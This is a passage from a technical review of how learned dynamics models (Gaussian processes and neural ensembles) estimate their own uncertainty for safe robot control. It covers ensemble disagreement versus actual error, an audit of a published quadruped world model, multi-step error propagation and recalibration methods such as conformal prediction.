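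The test used a simulated pendulum whose controller started with a slightly wrong mass, 0.149 kg instead of 0.150 kg. The GP learned the resulting model error, and the controller propagated the GP's error bound over a few planned steps. Over 50 runs, the approximate GP gathered about as much information as the exact one, and its computing time hardly depended on the size of the initial dataset. With δ = 0.05 for each of the two state coordinates, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 90%.

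The simulated pendulum experiment used B = 20 for both coordinates, so β was above 20 even before adding the noise term. This large multiplier was workable because the simulated sensors were very accurate, with a noise standard deviation of at most 0.0005, which let σ become tiny. B was chosen using noise-free samples of the model error, which a real pendulum can't supply.

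## How well does disagreement within a neural ensemble match the real error?

No theorem like the one for GPs links an ensemble's σ to its error, so the match has to be measured. In experiments so far, disagreement often ranks a model's errors well but is usually much smaller than the actual error. The ranking can also fail when conditions change.

### Why networks disagree where data are scarce

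A large network has more weights than the data can determine, and the random starting values settle the rest. A simplified model shows how. Let the prediction be φ(z)ᵀw, where φ(z) is a fixed list of features of the state and action and w is a list of weights, with more weights than recorded transitions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves w only along the feature vectors of the recorded inputs. In every other direction, w keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation s, the disagreement within a large, fully trained ensemble is

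σ(z) = s × ‖φ⊥(z)‖

where φ⊥(z) is the part of φ(z) at right angles to all the recorded feature vectors. At a recorded input this part is zero, so the networks agree. At an unfamiliar input it is usually not, so they disagree. Real networks also learn their features, which makes the formula only a rough guide for them.

The formula contains neither f nor the recorded outcomes. If an engineer doubles s, the disagreement doubles, although the data and the cart are the same. If a gust pushed the cart 10 cm off course during a recording, the networks still agree at that input because they all fit the same recorded value. Disagreement also leaves out how the predictions would change with a different sample of data, although in the experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), randomness in training had a larger effect than the choice of sample.

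### Why disagreement need not equal the error

Let S² be the average squared error of a single network, and let r be the average product of two networks' errors divided by S². If their errors are unrelated, r is 0, and if they always make the same error, r is 1. For M networks, the averages are

squared error of the ensemble's mean: S² (1 + (M − 1)r) / M

squared disagreement: S² (M − 1)(1 − r) / M

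Suppose five networks each mispredict the cart's position by about 3 cm, and their errors have correlation r. With r = 0, most of the errors cancel in the mean prediction, which is wrong by 1.3 cm, while the disagreement is 2.7 cm. With r = 0.8, the mean is wrong by 2.7 cm and the disagreement is only 1.2 cm. The two match when r is 0.375, but training does not push r towards that value. Adding networks helps little, because at r = 0.8 the disagreement would be only half the error even with unlimited networks.

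Shared biases raise r, and the networks tend to have them because they usually have the same architecture, data and training procedure. Jiménez and colleagues note that resampling the data or using dropout doesn't avoid this, because both methods regularise the networks, which adds its own bias. Under misspecification, r can reach 1, as it did for the straight-line networks that all predicted 0.83 m for a push of 1 m.

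Flexible networks can also converge to nearly the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for networks that process graph-structured data, such as measurements from a road network. The networks' predictions stayed similar even when the inputs shifted and the errors grew, and under that shift the ensemble improved the logarithmic score by less than 3%.

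The networks in an ensemble can also agree on inputs far from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with its training inputs. It can detect an unfamiliar input only if its networks happen to predict different outputs for it.

Even under ideal conditions, the spread of a small ensemble's predictions is a poor estimate of uncertainty. Suppose f(z) and the five predictions are six independent draws from the same Gaussian. About 13% of the time, σ is less than half the true standard deviation. The interval μ ± 2σ contains f(z) only 82% of the time instead of 95%. For 99.9% coverage, the interval μ ± βσ needs a β of 10.5 instead of the usual 3.29.

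### Other ways to get uncertainty from a network

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. In the experiment by Sluijterman and colleagues, dropout's uncertainty estimates were lowest where data were scarcest.

Bayesian neural networks try to describe all the weights that are plausible given the data. Computing this exactly is infeasible, so engineers approximate it. A Laplace approximation trains one network and puts a Gaussian around its weights, wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. It covers only functions close to that one solution. Variational methods learn a simple distribution over the weights during training. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles generally outperform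 them. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise cites recent evidence that ensembles are more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives, though this comparison doesn't show that ensembles are well calibrated in absolute terms.

Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018, are meant to keep ensemble members from agreeing far from the data. Each member's prediction is the sum of a trained network and a fixed network with random weights. Training offsets the fixed network's contribution near the data but not elsewhere, so the members keep disagreeing far from the data. But the engineer still chooses the scale of the fixed network's output, which sets the scale of σ in those regions.

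### A test on a four-legged robot

Singh tested the disagreement of a published ensemble in detail. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, is a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its follow-up, RWM-U, trains a control policy entirely inside such a simulator. RWM-U subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the reward to discourage the policy from exploiting the model's errors.

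Singh examined the trained model that the original authors released and also rebuilt the model from their papers. Before training, the rebuilt model's outputs exactly matched those of the released code. He tested the released model on all ten recorded episodes, or 20 trajectories. No file records which episodes it was trained on, so its training data may have included some or all of the test data. For the rebuilt models, Singh withheld two episodes from training, which gave four test trajectories. He later repeated the training five times, withholding a different pair of episodes each time, which gave 20 test trajectories.

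He also wrote down 35 decision rules, each stating which result would lead to which verdict. Timestamps show that 34 of them predate the data that tested them, some by only a few minutes. Singh wrote the remaining rule 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, and he withdrew the claim that it was pre-registered. Writing the rules before the data exist prevents a researcher from choosing the criterion after seeing the result. Several of the verdicts went against the original papers or were inconclusive.

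#### Good ranking

The rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error is for 100 steps, the length of RWM-U's own imagined runs. Besides the step counter, Singh compared disagreement with another signal that needs no ensemble, which is how far the model predicts the robot's state will move in the next step. On 70 shorter test sections, disagreement had a linear correlation of 0.68 with the error, compared with 0.40 for predicted movement. Over the full 368 predicted steps, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47, a difference too small to be reliable with only 20 trajectories.

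The correlation of 0.61 is partly due to some trajectories being harder to predict than others throughout. When Singh removed differences between trajectories and between steps, the correlation fell to 0.42. Disagreement is therefore more useful for identifying a bad trajectory than for finding the dangerous moment within it.

#### Wrong size

At one step, 16% of the errors were within 1σ, and σ had to be 6.6 times larger to cover 68% of them. At 100 steps, coverage was 4.6% and the required factor was 31. At 368 steps, the factor was 42.

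The released model's mean squared error at one step was 174 times what its disagreement implied, so by that measure σ was about 13 times too small. Matching coverage gives a factor half as large. It understates the problem because the largest errors, which are the ones that matter for safety, exceeded σ by much more than typical errors did.

Singh attributes part of the shortfall to the network's design. The five predictors share most of their layers and differ only in a small final part, so 89% of each predictor's weights are identical to the others'. They can disagree only in how they process the shared layers' output. If those layers lose some information about the robot's state, all five predictors lose it. To measure the effect, Singh trained five fully separate networks and compared them with rebuilt versions of the original design.

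| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Squared error ÷ squared error implied by σ, one step | 1σ coverage at 100 steps | Same, with separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 174 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Rebuilt, shared layers | 4 | 7.6 | 8.2% | 46% |
| Five separate networks | 4 | 2.6 | 15.3% | 60% |

By the formula above, ratios of 7.6 and 2.6 correspond to r values of roughly 0.9 and 0.7, so even the separate networks made largely the same errors. At 100 steps, the ratio of error to disagreement was half as large for the separate networks. About 70% of that improvement came from greater disagreement and the rest from smaller errors.

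In the repeated training runs, separate networks similarly improved the ratio by a factor of 1.8 on 20 trajectories. They had 3.5 times as many weights in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing layers. When Singh gave both designs the same number of weights, the ratio again improved by a factor of 1.8, but he tested only four trajectories, too few to establish whether the gain was real.

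#### Why the noise estimate collapsed

Each predictor also outputs a noise standard deviation, which RWM-U doesn't use in its penalty. In the released model, this standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The RWM-U paper interprets the low value as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but Singh traced it to the loss function.

The usual loss for a probabilistic ensemble is lowest when the predicted variance matches the squared error. The released code instead draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the recorded state. Writing τ for the predicted noise standard deviation, the average loss is

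(s′ − μ)² + τ²

This loss is lowest at τ = 0, however noisy the environment is. If the prediction is wrong by 3 cm, the loss is 18 with τ = 3 cm and 9 with τ = 0, so training always pushes τ toward 0.

Singh checked this on artificial data with known noise that varied 25-fold across the inputs. The estimate was 22 times too small and almost constant under the released loss. The usual loss gave about the right overall level, but the estimate still followed the variation only weakly. Only one of ten other public codebases that use the same kind of variance output offered the faulty loss, and only as an option. The fault doesn't explain the small disagreement, since separate networks trained with the usual loss were no better calibrated than those trained with the released one.

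#### Separate rollouts and rescaling

To predict many steps ahead, RWM-U averages the five predictions at each step and feeds the average back to all five predictors. The disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only how much they differ in predicting one step from the same history, whereas the error has accumulated over all 100. When each predictor instead continued from its own predictions, the released model's coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On the 20 trajectories from repeated training, coverage with these separate rollouts was 42% with shared layers and 48% for three separate networks. All three figures are well below 68%.

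Singh also multiplied σ by a different factor for each prediction length, fitting the factors on nine episodes and testing them on the tenth. This brought the released model's 1σ coverage to about 68% at every length, whereas a single factor for all lengths gave 69% at one step but only 21% at 368 steps. Even with separate factors, the 2σ intervals at 100 steps contained only 84% of outcomes rather than the expected 95%.

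The result was less clear on episodes not used to train the model. Coverage at 100 steps averaged 67% over all tests, but only 72 of 180 combinations of rescaling factor, test data and prediction length came within ten percentage points of the target. Rescaling did not restore calibration by the rule Singh had set beforehand. Factors fitted to one model also failed on another.

These results all come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and from a dataset about 0.1% as large as the original Robotic World Model dataset. Singh trained no policy, so the results don't show how much the small σ would harm a robot that relies on it.

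### Evidence from other systems

Singh's distinction between ranking and size goes back to Lu and colleagues, who studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting. These methods often train on a penalised reward, r − λu. Here r is the reward, u is a measure of the model's uncertainty and λ is a weight. Lu and colleagues compared six choices of u on simulated running and hopping robots. They first trained policies without a penalty, picked those that exploited the model most, and replayed the imagined steps in the true simulator to measure the model's errors.

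The total standard deviation, √(σ² + v), was among the best measures. On data from other policies, its rank correlation with the squared error was 0.82 for the runner and 0.79 for the hopper. On steps from exploitative policies, the correlation stayed at 0.79 for the hopper but fell to 0.61 for the runner. So the measure can become worse at ranking errors in the states that an agent searching for reward will visit.

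Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties detected large model errors better than they detected distance from the training data. Some distant inputs received low uncertainty. This is harmless if the model generalises well there, but the researchers also mention feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal values and so can't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

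Earlier papers disagree on whether the penalty measures noise, epistemic uncertainty, or both, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). The 2026 paper on the optimism-pessimism trade-off uses the largest noise estimate from any ensemble member as the penalty, which would be close to zero in a model trained with RWM-U's loss.

#### Rankings that fail

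Two 2026 studies tested models that predict from camera images. A fixed, pretrained vision network turns each image into a compressed description, and the models predict how that description will change. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors only near the training data. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, report figures for the ensemble most like their own. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, no better than chance, when actions were random. Vakalis also found that combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking worse in both transfers tested.

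Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors for a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They converted the predictions back into block positions to measure errors in physical units. For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error. The correlation fell to near chance over long imagined runs.

They then changed the physics in the middle of 200 runs. A slippery floor made the one-step error 2.79 times as large, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which has no effect on the block, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. They explain that the predictors read the block's position from the images but do not use its response to the last push, which is where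 a change in friction would show.

A GP would also fail this test if its inputs were only the current state and action, because its σ doesn't depend on recent outcomes. The formal bounds assume that f stays the same, but a newly slippery floor changes it. The error between the last prediction and the actual outcome did grow, by a factor of 2.08, but it can be measured only after the robot has taken the step.

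Differences between the models may explain the conflict with Singh's 0.90 over 100 steps. Singh's model receives measured joint positions and velocities, while Khan and Šiljak's has to infer the block's motion from images. Khan and Šiljak's three predictors were also trained for about 5% as many steps as the original model and had more than twice its error. Each study covers only one task, so it is too early to say how often the ranking holds over a long prediction.

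### Is a good ranking enough?

Many engineers use disagreement only to decide where to trust a model, which doesn't require σ to be the right size. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop an imagined run when disagreement passes a threshold. This works only if the error is small wherever disagreement is below the threshold, which they argue is true if the model has enough capacity. Their racing robot and a safety filter that greatly reduced failures show that the approach can work in practice.

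A penalty weight can similarly correct for a constant error in the scale of σ. If σ is always ten times too small, λ can be ten times larger. The factor by which σ is too small grows with prediction length, but this may do little harm if an agent only compares imagined runs of equal length. In one of Singh's pre-registered tests, rescaling σ at each length did not change the order of the total penalties.

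The right weight or threshold is hard to find. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 simulated datasets. In six of the searches, the best penalty found was the total standard deviation, with weights ranging from 0.99 to 37.28. Differences in reward and in the length of the imagined runs explain some of that range, but a weight tuned on one task may still be far off on another.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) shows how much a wrong penalty weight can hurt performance, using networks that predict future reward instead of the next state. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score by 6% on a walking task, from 82.5 to 77.4, and by 76% on a hopping task, from 58.1 to 13.7. Each number comes from a single training run. An engineer can keep trying weights in a simulator until one works, but on a real machine each bad guess may cause the crash that the penalty was meant to prevent.

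A safety margin is more demanding than a penalty because it has to hold for every push, but a single exception barely changes a rank correlation. Suppose the error is exactly 2σ for 999 pushes, so a margin of βσ with β = 2 covers them all. Another push has the largest error, 6 cm, but the smallest σ, 0.1 cm. The rank correlation between σ and error over all 1,000 pushes is still 0.994. Covering the exception requires β = 60, which gives a push with σ = 2 cm a margin of 1.2 m on a 2 m track. If the networks had agreed completely on the exception, σ would be zero and no β would be large enough.

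## Does one-step calibration carry over to whole trajectories?

To brake in time or return to a safe region, the agent has to predict many steps ahead. It usually does this with a rollout, feeding each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. Even if each one-step prediction is well calibrated, the final prediction can be badly overconfident, depending on how the errors combine.

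### How errors grow

Let s_t be the true state after t steps, ŝ_t the predicted state and e_t the distance between them. Both trajectories use the same actions, and there is no noise. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε at every predicted state. Suppose also that f has Lipschitz constant L in the state, so that two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most Ld apart. Then:

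1. The next error is |f(s_t, a_t) − μ(ŝ_t, a_t)|.
2. Adding and subtracting f(ŝ_t, a_t) splits this into |f(s_t, a_t) − f(ŝ_t, a_t)|, which is at most L e_t, and |f(ŝ_t, a_t) − μ(ŝ_t, a_t)|, which is at most ε.
3. So e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + ε. Starting from e_0 = 0 and repeating this H times gives

e_H ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

The closed form on the right applies when L ≠ 1. With ε = 0.01 m and L = 1.2, the bound is 0.26 m after ten steps and 1.87 m after twenty, almost the length of the 2 m track. With L = 1 it is 0.10 m after ten steps, and with L = 0.8 it stays below 0.05 m.

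Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, use the same argument but add a noise bound to ε at each step. They reduce L by planning with a feedback controller that corrects deviations and by choosing a suitable distance measure. For a simulated car, this gave L = 1.0016, so 51 steps multiply ε by only 53. With L = 1.2, the factor would be about 55,000.

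The limit ε has to hold at the predicted states, and a long rollout may reach states unlike any in the test data.

### One lasting error or many fresh ones

Suppose errors in the cart's position simply add up. A constant bias of 0.01 m per step then becomes 1.0 m over 100 steps. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 m mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 m.

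Errors about f usually behave more like the constant bias. If the model underestimates the friction in the cart's axle, it overestimates the effect of every push, whereas gusts are new at each step. A rollout should therefore draw one possible f at the start and keep it throughout, but draw new noise at every step. Many methods instead draw a new model error at every step, as if it were noise.

Suppose σ = 0.01 m is right for one step, there is no noise, and the error stays constant during each rollout. If we draw each step's error independently, the predicted standard deviation after H steps is 0.01√H m, but the real one is 0.01H m. The predicted 95% intervals therefore cover 95% of outcomes after one step, 46% after ten and 16% after 100. Even if the error varies between steps and every pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.1, the real standard deviation after 100 steps is 0.33 m,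 over three times the predicted 0.1 m.

One-step tests cannot detect this problem. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, compare two GPs that have the same mean and variance at every input but length scales of 10 and 0.1. They approximate them by the systems

s′ = 0.95s + θ + w, with one θ for the whole trajectory

s′ = 0.95s + θ + w, with a new θ at every step

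If θ has standard deviation 1, its contribution to the long-run spread is 20 in the first system and 3.2 in the second. Methods that assume independent steps predict 3.2 for both.

Sampling the system more often can make the underestimate of uncertainty worse. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show this for a system that settles at rate a towards a point the model doesn't know exactly. A method that treats successive steps of length h as independent predicts a long-run variance of tanh(ah/2) times the correct value. With a = 1 per second, the predicted standard deviation is 22% of the correct value for steps of 0.1 s and 7% for steps of 0.01 s. They conclude that earlier work using this kind of multi-step prediction has probably underestimated uncertainty, but say the extent needs further study.

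### What each propagation method guarantees

The table shows the margin each of the main methods gives on either side of the cart's predicted position after 100 steps, with no noise, σ = 0.01 m and β = 2. The first margin is for a constant error, and the second is for errors that are unrelated from step to step.

| Method | Constant error | Unrelated errors | Valid outer bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
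| *Correct 2σ margin* | 2.0 m | 0.2 m | |
| Worst-case ellipsoids | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | Yes, if the uniform error bound holds |
| Linearised Gaussian, independent steps | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | No |
| Ensemble, new network at each step | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | No |
| One sampled GP function per rollout | 2.0 m | 0.2 m | Only with an added margin |
| Noise only | 0 m | 0 m | Only if the model has no bias |

#### Worst-case ellipsoids

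Koller and colleagues enclose the possible states in an ellipsoid and move it forward one step at a time. At each step, they map the ellipsoid to a new one by linearising their approximate physics model at the centre. They then enlarge the new ellipsoid by the model's error bound, βσ, and by a Lipschitz bound on the approximation's error away from the centre. If the system has no noise and the error bound holds, the true state stays inside the ellipsoid at every step of every plan.

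The method is conservative because it assumes the worst error separately at each step. It therefore allows for combinations of errors that no single f could produce, such as the same push from the same state falling short once and overshooting later. Fitting ellipsoids around other shapes loosens the bounds further. In four dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid around a box extends twice as far along each axis as the box does.

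Koller and colleagues warn that the ellipsoids can quickly become unreasonably large if the plan fixes all actions in advance, so they plan with feedback. Even so, when Prajapat and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method to a car making an evasive lane change, the ellipsoids grew exponentially within 14 steps (0.84 seconds) and were too large to compute beyond that.

Planning an emergency stop usually requires predicting less far ahead than planning to drive well. Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories that share their first action. They check a short route back to safety with the ellipsoids and estimate performance further ahead with an approximation that needs less computation.

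#### Linearised Gaussian propagation

The cheaper approximation is often a Gaussian whose variance follows the rule

next variance = F² × current variance + σ² + λ²

where F is the slope of the model's mean prediction at the current predicted state. The rule ignores the curvature of f and assumes independent errors, so it can underestimate the spread for either reason.

Hewing and colleagues correct the independence assumption by including the GP's covariance between steps, which makes the computation grow with the square of the number of steps instead of linearly. Their method was almost perfect for the constant offset θ. It made large errors when θ was instead an unknown gain multiplying the state, because it evaluates the uncertainty only along the mean prediction. As that prediction approaches zero, the gain has almost no effect on it, but the gain still affects real trajectories that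 are further from zero.

#### Ensembles and sampled GP functions

PETS, Chua and colleagues' 2018 ensemble method, simulates many trajectories by drawing each next state from one of its networks. In the version that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe as typical, the simulation picks a network at random at every step, so lasting differences between the networks average out. Using the same network throughout each rollout, as Singh does, avoids this, but it gives only as many candidates for f as there are networks. If all the networks share a bias, none of the rollouts will correct for it.

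A GP can supply any number of candidates. Hewing and colleagues sample a trajectory from it as follows:

1. Draw the next state from the GP's prediction.
2. Add this imagined transition to the GP's data.
3. Draw the following state from the updated GP, and repeat.

When later draws are consistent with earlier ones, the trajectories follow the GP's exact distribution, but computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. Approximating the sampled function by a sum of simple waves takes less computation. Ten waves were enough in the examples in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), but complex systems typically need hundreds or a few thousand. The paper also warns that covering the possible trajectories by sampling becomes hard over long horizons.

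*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires a safe plan to satisfy the constraints for every plausible f, with each f held fixed for the whole plan. A finite sample can't check every function, so the true trajectory may lie outside all the sampled ones. In their reachability paper, Prajapat and colleagues address this by drawing enough functions that, with high probability, at least one is within a small distance of the true f everywhere. They then surround each sampled trajectory with a margin that grows by the Lipschitz formula, which multiplies only this small distance and the noise. If sampling reduces ε from 0.01 m to 0.001 m, the margin after ten steps with L = 1.2 is 2.6 cm instead of 26 cm.

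With 20 million sampled functions, the predicted region for the car stayed on the track for all 51 steps. But the noise limit was only 10⁻⁶, so the experiment hardly tested the method's remaining weakness, its assumption of worst-case noise. Computation time is another obstacle. In a pendulum simulation with 70 functions, each planning update took about 105 milliseconds, while the simulated time step was 15 milliseconds.

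#### Propagating only the noise

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach with Infoprop. It combines the networks' predictions into one mean and one noise variance v, and simulates only the noise. The disagreement σ instead determines when to stop the rollout. At each step, Infoprop computes

ambiguity variance = vσ² / (v + σ²)

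which measures how uncertain the real next state remains after the model has produced a sample. With a noise standard deviation of 0.10 m and σ = 0.03 m, the ambiguity is about 0.029 m. Infoprop converts this into an entropy, a measure of lost information. It stops if one step loses too much or if the total loss over the rollout passes a second threshold.

Frauenknecht and colleagues report that drawing a new network at each step makes trajectories spread too widely. This seems to contradict Hewing and colleagues because the two papers compare the spread with different things. Infoprop generates training data that should resemble real trajectories, so Frauenknecht and colleagues compare the spread with the effect of noise alone. Hewing and colleagues also count uncertainty about which f is true, which a safety margin has to include.

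On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real data for up to 100 steps, whereas two earlier methods stopped theirs after at most 10 or 11. Infoprop's rollouts don't give an outer bound, though, because the method assumes that bias is negligible and that the networks don't underestimate the noise. It sets its thresholds from the model's own uncertainty on recorded transitions, not from measured errors. If all the networks share a bias of 0.01 m per step, that bias won't trigger either threshold, and the cart's predicted position can be 1 m off after 100 steps.

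In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a bound for systems with limited noise. They propagate the noise variance by linearisation and enlarge it at each step to cover the linearisation error. The resulting ellipsoids contain every reachable state if the same two assumptions hold wherever the plan uses the model.

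To keep the plan in such regions, they require v / (v + σ²) to exceed a threshold. This test is more lenient where there is more noise. With σ = 0.03 m, the ratio is 0.92 if the noise standard deviation is 0.10 m, but 0.10 if it is 0.01 m. Yet a constant error of 0.03 m per step adds up to 3 m over 100 steps, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 m per step adds up to a standard deviation of only 1 m.

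### Testing at the planner's horizon

To find out whether the predictions hold over the whole plan, the engineer has to test them at the length the planner uses:

1. Divide the held-out episodes into non-overlapping windows of H steps, where H is the planner's horizon.
2. Start the model from the first recorded state in each window and predict the rest with the planner's own propagation method.
3. Compute the coverage and the variance of the standardised residual z separately for each number of steps ahead.
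4. Count the windows in which every recorded state lies inside its predicted region. A guarantee for the whole trajectory requires this joint count, because a cart that leaves the region at step 40 may be back inside by step 100.

The variance of z shows how the errors combine. If the planner assumes independent errors but the real error is the same at every step, the variance equals the number of steps when there is no noise. In Singh's robot model, σ also fell further short as the horizon grew.

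Long windows can also reveal errors that noise hides in a one-step test. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 m and the model error 0.01 m, and the model estimates both correctly. One-step coverage is 95%, so testing more single transitions will not reveal a fault. If the model error is constant within each window but the planner treats it as independent between steps, coverage after 100 steps is only 84%. About 40 independent windows are enough to detect this with 80% power.

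The choice of actions can bias the test. If a gust pushes the cart right, the recorded controller pushes left in response. Replaying that push in a model without the gust sends the predicted cart too far left. The engineer should therefore use action sequences fixed in advance or, if the planner relies on feedback, apply the same feedback rule to the model's predicted states.

Ordinary logs may also lack plans followed to the end, because many planners carry out only the first action and then plan again. To collect some, the engineer can occasionally let the machine complete a planned return to the safe region, starting well away from the constraint.

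Comparing the overall spread of predicted and real trajectories, as in the Infoprop experiments, is not enough, because a climatological model would pass.

Calibrating over longer windows requires more data. Supporting 99.9% coverage takes 3,000 independent cases. If each case is a whole 100-step trajectory, that is 300,000 steps, or 100 minutes of driving at 50 readings per second.

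## Can recalibration repair a model, and does the repair last during exploration?

An engineer can recalibrate a model that fails these tests instead of retraining it. Recalibration keeps the predictions μ and corrects only the predicted uncertainty, using recorded transitions held out from training. It works well while new transitions resemble the recorded ones, but an exploring agent keeps changing which transitions it encounters.

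### Three ways to recalibrate

#### A single scale factor

The simplest repair multiplies the predicted standard deviation by one number. The engineer computes the standardised residual z for each calibration transition and takes

c = √(average of z²)

If the model predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm and the actual standard deviation of its errors is 3 cm, the scaling factor c is 3. If the errors are Gaussian, 200 independent cases are enough to estimate c with a standard error of about 5%.

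The factor c corrects the typical size of the errors but not the shape of their distribution. In the earlier example of a wheel that slips in 2% of pushes, the variance of z was already 1. So c is 1 and the repair changes nothing, although the half-width of the 99.9% interval should be 8.1 standard deviations instead of 3.29.

#### Quantile mapping

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the whole predicted distribution:

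1. Compute u = F(s′) for each calibration transition, as for the reliability curve.
2. Let R(p) be the height of that curve at p, and smooth it with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases.
3. Replace every predicted probability F(x) with R(F(x)).

In their example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, so recalibration changes the predicted probability of falling below that value to 80%. The new 95% quantile is higher. It is the original model's quantile at the level p where R(p) = 0.95. If the errors are Gaussian and only their standard deviation is wrong in the model, this is the original 99.93% quantile.

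The recalibration mapping reduced a neural network's calibration error on all eight small datasets. It reduced a linear model's error on six and slightly increased it on two. Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibration only with enough independent data from one distribution, and they warn that a shift in the data can make a recalibrated quantile worse than the original.

#### Split conformal prediction

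Conformal prediction can also set the confidence multiplier β. Instead of ranking the raw errors, the engineer first divides each of the n calibration errors by the model's σ (or by the total standard deviation, if there is noise). For a target miss rate α,

β = the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It therefore falls at or below rank k with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α for the chosen rank. This guarantee holds for any number of cases and any model, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

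The rank must not exceed n, or the interval is infinite. The engineer therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 999 for 99.9%. At these minimum sizes β is the largest score, so it varies widely from one set of cases to another. The guarantee is an average over such sets, and the interval from any one set has about a 13% chance of a true miss rate more than twice the target. To be 95% confident that this particular interval has 99.9% coverage, the engineer still needs the 3,000 cases of the earlier test.

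#### One correction for every state

All three repairs apply the same correction everywhere. Suppose σ is right for the 95% of transitions in the middle of the track and three times too small for the 5% near the wall. The scale factor is then 1.18, and the rescaled 95% intervals cover 96% of outcomes overall but only 56% near the wall.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) reports that such global corrections are of limited use for safe planning because a planner can't use them to steer a robot towards states where the model is more reliable. Its method uses camera images to adjust the correction to the surroundings, including in environments where nobody has collected data. The impossibility theorems show that no method can guarantee coverage at every state without further assumptions, so this approach depends on similar-looking places having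 similar errors.

### The experiments of Malik and colleagues

Kuleshov and colleagues had tried recalibration on one small planning task, ordering groceries for four stores, where it earned 1.3% more than an ensemble. Malik and colleagues turned it into a general procedure for reinforcement learning:

1. Run the agent and add the new transitions to the dataset.
2. Split the dataset into a training part and a calibration part.
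3. Train the dynamics model on the first part and fit the recalibration on the second.
4. Plan the next trial with the recalibrated model, and repeat.

Their first test used contextual bandits, a simpler problem in which an agent sees a description, picks one of several actions and receives a reward, with no next state to predict. The agent used LinUCB, which fits a linear model and picks the action with the highest upper confidence limit on its reward. The table gives the total reward over 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten trials.

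| Dataset | LinUCB | Recalibrated | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

On the synthetic data, the linear model was already adequate, so there was nothing to repair. The gain was large on Census, where the model did not fit the data, but the recalibrated agent still earned only half of the possible reward because recalibration does not improve the predictions themselves. The gain on Mushroom barely exceeded the combined uncertainty of the two results.

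They then recalibrated a version of PETS, with a separate correction for each coordinate of the next state. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method had needed. The recalibrated version did at least as well as the original on the other two control tasks.

Malik and colleagues point out that an agent relying on a miscalibrated 90% interval is more likely to enter a failure state, but their experiments measured reward and didn't count failures. Their learning curves for the control tasks plot the highest reward so far, which can't fall when a later trial goes badly.

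An inventory task in the same paper shows why reward is a poor substitute for measuring safety. Recalibration cut shortages from 5.4% to 2.8% of the goods shipped but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. The reward improved because it weighted shortages and waste equally. If waste had been the safety constraint, recalibration would have made the agent less safe.

### What the theorem about policy values assumes

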